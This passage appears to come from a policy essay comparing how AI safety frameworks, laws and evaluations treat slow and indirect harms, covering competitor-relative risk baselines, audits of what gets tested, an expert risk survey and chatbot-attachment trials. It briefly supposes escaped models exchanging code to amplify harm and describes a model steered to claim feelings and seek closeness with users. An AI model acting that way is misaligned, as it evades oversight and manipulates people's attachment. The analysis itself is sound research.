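These legal thresholds are far below OpenAI's own. A billion dollars is at most a two-hundredth of "hundreds of billions". The words "materially contribute" also cover indirect causes, since the model need not be the only cause or the last one. But the requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes cumulative harm. Suppose a model's faulty medical advice contributed to 500 deaths in a year, each in a different household. The total would be ten times the legal threshold, but no single incident would come close to it.

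New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a slightly different test. A developer's model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Under that version, the harm did not have to come from a single incident, but it had to involve either weapons of mass destruction or crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Harm by another person was excluded unless the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

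The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident, and small harms add up when a model reaches many people. The main restriction is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model could flatter users just as harmfully, a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to its most advanced model.

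Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over those. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were concerned that an earlier draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final list partly addresses that concern by including harmful manipulation.

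| Text | Harm covered | Size threshold | Single event required? | Indirect causes covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but harm must be immediate or irremediable | Yes, if the pathway is identifiable |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion | For those figures, yes | Yes: "materially contribute" |
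| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Weapons, sabotage, automated research | No figure | No | Yes, explicitly for sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Severe harm | Not for manipulation | Yes, through misuse |
| California, SB 53 | Listed conduct involving weapons, crime or loss of control | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Yes | Yes: "materially contribute" |
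| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Weapons and autonomous crime | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No | Yes, within limits |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Health, safety, rights, society; four risks always assessed | No figure | No | Yes, if foreseeable |

All seven texts allow for at least some indirect causes, so the common charge that assessors ignore indirect harm is too broad to describe them. They are much weaker on harm that accumulates through ordinary use without anyone intending it. Only the EU definition clearly includes such harm, but the EU's four compulsory risks centre on misuse and loss of control.

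Legislators have borrowed from company frameworks, and companies have borrowed from one another. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. An omission in an early framework could therefore have carried over into later frameworks and the laws.

### The case for narrow definitions

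A law needs a trigger that a company can recognise and a court can check. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they face fines if they break the commitments in their published frameworks, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The 15-day deadline has to run from a specific date, which a cyberattack has but a gradual loss of independent judgment doesn't. If legislators made developers responsible for every distant effect on society, companies couldn't know when they were breaking the law, and regulators would have trouble proving it.

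A narrow framework also helps a company concentrate. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover every obligation it has. If a framework had fifty categories, staff might fill it in without much thought. Anthropic has proposed similar limits for a US federal law, which would focus on weapons of mass destruction and misaligned autonomous models and apply only to the largest developers.

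These are good reasons to define an *incident* narrowly, but weaker reasons to leave slow harms out of an *assessment*. A regulator could require a periodic review of slow harms without fining anyone for a decline in public trust, and Anthropic's regular risk reports already have a suitable timetable. A precise threshold can also be poorly justified. Kasirzadeh points out that companies gave no rigorous justification for their numerical thresholds, and that a developer could favour a high death threshold to escape scrutiny. The death thresholds in the table range from 50 to thousands.

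### From text to practice

A company may do more or less than its framework requires, so the framework's wording is a poor guide to how much testing a particular model received, even for the dangers at the top of every list. Anthropic studied sycophancy and used the results in training although no threshold required it to, and Google has run experiments with human participants on a category it still calls exploratory. OpenAI, however, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week that it revised its framework, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under that framework and can reject the advice of the company's internal safety group.

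## Measuring each model against earlier or rival models

Even for the dangers at the top of every company's list, the result of an assessment depends on what the developer compares the model with. *Absolute risk* is the total risk, while *marginal risk* is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline state of the world. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that developers increasingly focus on marginal risk. The brief calls this sensible in general but objects to one version of it.

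It describes four baselines. A developer can compare a new model with human performance on the same task, with an earlier state of the world (such as one with only the models of 2023), with its own previous model, or with a competitor's model. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. With invented scores for the baselines, the comparisons might look like this:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Increase with the new model |
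|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 45% | 15 points |
| Best model of 2023 | 20% | 40 points |
| The company's previous model | 56% | 4 points |
| A competitor's current model | 59% | 1 point |

A developer could present the same test result as a large increase or as almost none, depending on the comparison. Each comparison is legitimate. The comparison with 2023 shows how far the ability has grown since then, regardless of who was responsible, and the comparison with the competitor shows how much this release adds to what people can already get. But the last two baselines tend to rise with every release.

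### How small increases compound

Suppose a company compares each model with the one before and treats any increase in risk of up to 15% as negligible. Each of its next ten models is 10% riskier than the last. All ten pass, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the original model (1.1¹⁰). If the company had compared every model with the original, the second would have failed, because its risk was 21% higher. Even a limit of twice the original risk would have ruled out the eighth.

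The example is a hypothetical case that the method would permit. In practice, better safeguards can make a new model less risky than the last one. The importance of a 2.6-fold increase also depends on the starting risk. A yearly chance of one in a billion would rise to 2.6 in a billion, which is still tiny, but the same ten releases would raise a chance of one in a thousand to about one in 385. The company would need at least a rough estimate of absolute risk to know which situation it was in.

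The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes this problem in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It uses the term "risk creep" for cases in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but the additions compound. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model. When several companies measure their models against one another's, the ten releases needed for the 2.6-fold increase could come from five companies releasing two each.

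Risk creep is relevant to *W*, the weight assessors give to cumulative harm, but does not settle *H*. As with the factories on the lake, it could happen even if every company correctly measured the risk it added. It could affect biological and cyber risks as easily as slow social harms.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Williams and colleagues count thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, including Shanghai AI Lab, which is not on METR's list of twelve. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the references are indirect. Amazon compares its models with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models, and Microsoft mentions models that anyone can download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and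 described circumstances in which they might weaken their own safeguards because a rival's were weaker.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger. OpenAI plans to revise the framework but was still applying it in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities.

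Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025 from version 3.0, which preceded the current version 3.1. Version 3.0 still allowed lower security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

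Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk "would be small". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this exception but still promised safeguards that would hold risks "below acceptable levels".

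Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither the exception nor the promise that the exception qualified. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It has instead added disclosure rules that require it to analyse, in regular risk reports, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

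If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules would make risk creep easier to see, but they don't set a limit on it.

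Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. If every competitor whose model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their efforts, and to delay development and deployment until it does. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make such an argument itself. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition is met.

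Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice lets a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how to secure it. They find it less clear whether a company may use a competitor's model to justify weaker protection against other dangers.

### When a rival's model is a fair baseline

Before a company relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's model, it has to establish that the model is dangerous enough to justify this, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Judging capabilities can be hard even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Rivals may also exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret.

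If the company does know all this, the relative baseline works best for deliberate misuse. When a terrorist can already download a model that helps with a weapon, restricting a second, equally capable model may achieve little. But that is true only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist may know only the more famous model, or lack the computing power to run the downloadable one. Two models can also have different strengths and help more together than either would alone.

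Comparing a model with earlier or rival models can miss harm that grows with the number of users. Suppose a company with 10 million users drops its safeguards on medical advice, and the advice then seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, or 100 people. If a company with 500 million users did the same and its advice caused harm at the same rate, it would seriously harm another 5,000 people a year, although its model would be no more dangerous than the first company's. The second company would add nothing to the total only if its users would otherwise have used the first company's model.

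This objection is weaker against the clauses companies have written. OpenAI's clause covers only its Tracked Categories, which leave out medical advice and emotional dependence. The objection would matter much more if companies applied the same reasoning to slow social harms. A developer could then argue that its chatbot's flattery adds no harm because other chatbots already flatter their users.

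Williams and colleagues give the example of two risky models that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. Together they could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%, yet each company could correctly report 1%. A flaw that made both models fail in the same circumstances would bring the combined chance closer to 1%. But escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour, which would make the outcome worse than either company had assumed.

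### The defence of relative comparison

Companies still have good reasons to use marginal risk. Nobody has the records to estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe well, but a developer can test whether one model helps novices more than another. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed at one date doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI, and could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

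Anthropic justified its 2026 change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and colleagues answer that a competitor baseline also lets the least responsible company set the standard. Standards could fall quickly if one company lowered its own and others followed, or gradually through many small decisions that each looked justified. The researchers also warn that a company could be legally liable when several models contribute to the same harm. In their example, a worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully argue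 that precautions at that one mine wouldn't have prevented the illness, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

Meta's February 2025 framework came close to the mine owners' argument. Under the framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this rule means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other one.

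European transport regulation uses a relative standard that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This can hold each system's risk steady or reduce it, though total risk may still grow with traffic. The competitor clauses differ because they allow a company to do worse than it promised if a competitor does even worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one company's restraint can have a significant effect. He says that rivals become more interested in a safety practice once a few job candidates have told them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the conclusion, but it is some evidence against the claim that acting alone achieves little.

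A better test has just begun, now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is too early to tell whether competitors will follow. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and proposes legislation that would set speed limits for the industry. Such limits would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone and, with it, the need for competitor clauses.

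### Fixed dates and limits on total risk

Some frameworks tie a baseline to a date. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline in its test for "net new" harm. Such dates prevent a dangerous ability from seeming harmless merely because many models now have it. But they help decide whether a capability is dangerous, not how strong the safeguards must be, so OpenAI could judge a capability dangerous by the standards of 2021 and still relax its safeguards because of what a rival did last month.

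Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a fixed baseline can register gradual change. One way to meet it is for AI to progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Because the comparison is with progress before AI contributed much, rather than with last year's progress, small accelerations add up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It also admitted in its share offering prospectus that it had identified an earlier acceleration only after it happened, so warnings may come late even with a fixed baseline.

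Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a numerical cap on the total risk from the company's own models or from all developers' models combined. The closest provision is Anthropic's rule for when industry-wide risk is high, which calls for more explanation and wider approval but not for a halt.

Assessors can still judge absolute risk in words. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low. This judgment covers the level of risk, not just the latest increase, so it avoids the main fault of a moving baseline. But "low" covers a wide range, and a series of reports could all call the risk low while it grew 2.6-fold.

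## What published evaluations test and what experts rank as serious

The choice of baseline matters only for harms that somebody measures, and several research teams have counted which harms published evaluations cover. Their counts are evidence about *W*, the weight assessors give slow and indirect harms. A 2026 survey comes closer to measuring *H*, the share of expected harm that is slow or indirect, because it asked experts how much damage each of 24 AI risks might do. If both measurements were sound, comparing them would test fairly directly whether assessors underweight these harms, but each has serious flaws.

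### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an early evaluation framework, distinguishes three layers at which researchers can evaluate a model. The capability layer covers what the model produces, the human interaction layer covers people's use of it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For biological risks, researchers could examine first whether the model gives out dangerous information, then how hard it is for people to apply that information, and finally how a resulting pathogen might spread.

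The upper layers take longer to test. Some effects on users appear only after prolonged or frequent use, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. At the systemic layer, the framework recommends pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations, some of which require a model that people already use.

A test can also fail to measure the harm it was designed for. The framework cites a test of harmful stereotyping that scored how strongly a language model associated pairs of words, but some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". An audit that only counted tests would still have recorded stereotyping as covered.

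### What developers report when they release a model

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items to check consistency.

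Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' reports averaged 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates developers' neglect, because the researchers found many of the third-party reports by searching for evaluations of these subjects, such as bias, but included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned them.

Changes over time are better evidence. Meta reported in detail on bias when it released OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release in the sample. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Those quarters cover only four and eleven models, from different mixes of developers, but scores also fell within individual companies. A lack of methods can't explain the decline, since developers had reported these costs before.

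The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said that companies had stopped reporting because "the environment has become a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they support the suspicion that commercial incentives bias assessments.

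Among the best-known developers, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored zero on environmental costs. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

These scores are less informative about the balance between slow and sudden harms. Reuel and colleagues left out social effects such as inequality, lost trust and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. They also left out joint reports with evaluators such as METR, which covered subjects like biosecurity. The audit therefore omits both the slowest harms and the most sudden ones. Like other audits of published tests, it also misses unpublished work and can't show which results could have delayed a release.

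### What companies and universities study

Research papers are another measure of attention. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and effects on behaviour. After they divided credit for joint papers, 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%) matched. Of these matches, six corporate and 16 academic papers concerned behavioural subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion. None of those 22 covered addiction or people's relationships with AI systems.

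The 4% is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because it is a share of all papers on generative AI, most of which are about making models work better. Only 16% of the corporate papers concerned safety or reliability, so a company that devoted all its safety research to the eight areas would still have reached only about 16%. The keywords also miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. A study of "emotional dependence" would not count unless its title or abstract also contained a word such as "addictive" or "sycophancy". A technical paper on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, would count as behavioural.

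The study's eight areas did not include weapons or cyberattacks, so it can't show that companies prefer to research sudden harms. Commercial motives are also a less complete explanation because the figure for universities was similar, and academics have no product to protect. But academics often lack the data to study models in use, which Strauss and colleagues consider a large part of the problem.

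Their more useful evidence shows that corporate research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Even among papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use, according to a rough classification by two AI models.

The sample ends in March 2025, so it excludes Anthropic's study of personal guidance and Google's experiments on manipulation. Companies have published more on slow harms since then, and they hold usage records that nobody else can see. But their analyses have gaps too. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that built products on its models. If one of those products made its customers dependent, Clio would not have detected it.

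Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses conversation records to see which work tasks people bring to Claude. This shows where AI might affect jobs, but not who was dismissed or what happened to their wages. The company's scaling policy has no threshold for effects on employment.

### Sudden harms are thinly tested in public too

Developers often publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the dangerous abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Human experts classified a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then had the AI model that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the rest.

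More than 100,000 questions related to a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and about 56,000 to discriminatory bias. Only 31 related to cyberattacks and 17 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

The number of benchmark questions about a risk is a poor guide to how much companies prioritise it. The six benchmarks contain about 3,000 times as many questions about bias as about weapons of mass destruction, yet companies give these weapons higher priority in their safety frameworks. The counts are skewed because the six benchmarks are mostly general ones. The largest, MMLU, resembles a school examination in 57 subjects. Companies look for dangerous capabilities with specialised tests and trials, often private ones, and a single trial with human novices may be more informative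 than thousands of multiple-choice questions. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, a specialised test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but it isn't one of the six benchmarks they analysed.

The count is just as misleading for slow harms. The paper reports that 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, because it treats falsehoods and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the questions on falsehoods come from MMLU, since the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a sign that a model tends to state falsehoods. A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still gradually isolate a lonely user from friends. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that the questions don't test for falsehoods in long conversations.

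### A legal duty to look for diffuse harm

The closest thing to a legal duty to assess diffuse harm applies to online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include effects on elections, public debate, public health and users' mental well-being. Independent auditors check whether the companies comply.

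The duty has had some effect. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission did not have to prove how many people had become addicted. A similar rule for AI models could require developers to study dependence before a launch, even if regulators had not yet agreed on how much dependence is too much.

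However, the platforms write these assessments themselves, and the Act doesn't set a level of harm at which they must abandon a feature. A platform can therefore assess a risk as the Act requires and still judge it too leniently.

### How experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. The core team came from MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

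The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

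Without new measures, the risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale, so their order means little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differed more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation, 16.6% for competitive dynamics, and 12.8% for false information. But the margins of error still overlap. For example, the 95% interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

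Slow harms rank higher once the experts assume some effort to reduce the risks. Five risks then still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, power centralisation was at 11%, and inequality and unemployment was also at 11%. Three of the five are mainly slow. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points, while the figure for environmental harm fell by about five, from the 17% reported by the trade news site PPC Land in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The experts seem to have thought that ordinary precautions would do more against weapons and cyberattacks than against environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues caution that the highest figures also had the most room to fall.

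### From a ranking to a share of expected harm

These numbers don't determine *H*, because the survey's top severity level covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction. If all five catastrophes were equally bad and didn't overlap, the three slow risks would account for 34 of the 58 percentage points, or 59% of the expected harm. That share would fall to 12% if catastrophes from weapons and dangerous capabilities were on average ten times as bad as the others.

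The scale also makes it easier for economic harms to count as catastrophic. It equates $100 billion with a million deaths, but US government agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. The same thing happens at lower levels of the scale. A panellist quoted by PPC Land imagined 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 a year and lost a year's work because of AI. They would lose $10 million in total, which the scale puts on the same level as an accident that kills up to 99 people.

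Other features of the survey probably lowered the ratings of slow harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster at each level of the scale than a gradual social change. The five-year horizon also excludes most of the damage from harms that build up over decades.

The absolute probabilities are probably too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The panel gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigations. This suggests many panellists read the scale loosely or avoided very small numbers.

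Exaggeration could also distort the ranking, because different people rated different risks and may not have exaggerated equally. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities, and people who choose to study a risk may consider it unusually serious. One question avoids this problem because all 272 experts could choose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%, so concern about concentrated power is not confined to the specialists who study it.

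Overreliance came eighth on that question but twentieth by severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the category to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties. None of the severity scale's ten areas of harm is loneliness or mental health, so the experts may have worried about something the scale doesn't capture.

### Coverage beside ranking

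The table compares the experts' ratings with what the audits found. The percentages are estimated chances of catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Rating by Saeri and colleagues | Coverage in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0%; 12% with mitigations | 48 of 194,955 benchmark questions in Prandi and colleagues; companies also run specialised tests |
| AI misalignment | About 17%; 9% with mitigations | 813 benchmark questions in Prandi and colleagues, mostly about ethical theory |
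| Power centralisation | 18.0%; 11% with mitigations | No audit counted tests for it |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% with mitigations | No audit counted tests for it |
| Environmental harm | 12% with mitigations | Average score of 0.18 out of 3 in late 2025 in Reuel and colleagues |
| False information | 12.8% without mitigations | Over 100,000 benchmark questions, nearly all about single answers |
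| Overreliance | 20th of 24 by severity | 6 of 1,527 corporate papers on behavioural subjects in Strauss and colleagues |

Environmental harm is the clearest case of a harm that evaluations rarely cover but experts rank highly. Developers know how much computing power they use, and several used to publish it. Outsiders can't easily estimate the emissions themselves, because the same amount of computing causes different emissions in different places. One interviewee complained to Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power won't even reveal a data centre's postcode. But the high ranking comes from the smallest group of raters in the survey, and better reporting wouldn't necessarily change a release decision.

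The gap for power centralisation and unemployment is at least as wide, but it is harder to say what a developer should have tested. A model's score on a set of tasks can't show who will own the profits from automating them. Saeri and colleagues think these problems need competition policy and labour protections more than work by developers' safety teams. This supports dividing the work between developers and governments, but their panel gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governments and regulators similar scores. Most of the experts evidently didn't think developers could leave slow harms entirely to others.

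The case that risk assessments underweight overreliance is weaker. Companies had published little about it by early 2025, but the experts also ranked it near the bottom by severity. Anyone who thinks assessors neglect emotional dependence would have to argue that the experts underrated it too, perhaps because there was no category for mental health.

Developers test heavily for false information, but mainly by checking whether a single answer is correct. The experts were partly concerned that false beliefs would lead people to make harmful decisions, and a count of wrong answers can't show how often that happens.

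A shortage of public tests for slow harms is weak evidence of bias against them. Experts rank weapons and misalignment as serious risks, yet both barely appear in the public benchmarks, even though companies spend much of their safety effort on them. Companies could also be studying slow harms in private.

In their survey, Saeri and colleagues asked how dangerous each risk was, but not how much a test or safeguard would help reduce it. A developer with one more month before a launch might do more good by testing for a lower-ranked harm that it could fix, such as sycophancy, than by studying a higher-ranked one that no change to the model would prevent.

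## Studies of repeated AI use and of groups of AI agents

Several research teams have run randomised trials of repeated AI use, which can be done in a month. Others have experimented with groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a calendar or a code editor. Both kinds of experiment are designed to find harm that a test of one reply or one model would miss. They are relevant mainly to *H*, the share of expected harm that is slow or indirect. They also make a low *W* harder to excuse when a company could have tested for the harm.

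### Loneliness and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The first version of the paper reported small differences between these groups, such as slightly less loneliness among people who used voice. Li and colleagues point out that the updated version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

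The remaining finding was a correlation between heavier use and worse outcomes. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. In the paper's first version, the coefficient linking daily use to loneliness was only 0.03, with loneliness measured on a scale from 1 to 4.

This doesn't show that longer use made anyone lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.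 *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being and less human contact, but it is also observational.

Trials with a comparison group are more reassuring about loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, and the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after the first and second weeks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes a week-long experiment in which chatbot users were less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. A six-week study of students, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that a companion designed for wellness improved their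 well-being.

There is better evidence that attachment builds up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the relationship-seeking end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions a month later.

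At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warmer versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one conversation, that difference was about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. A test of single conversations would therefore have shown that people found the warmer versions more engaging, but missed the later increase in their interest in AI companionship.

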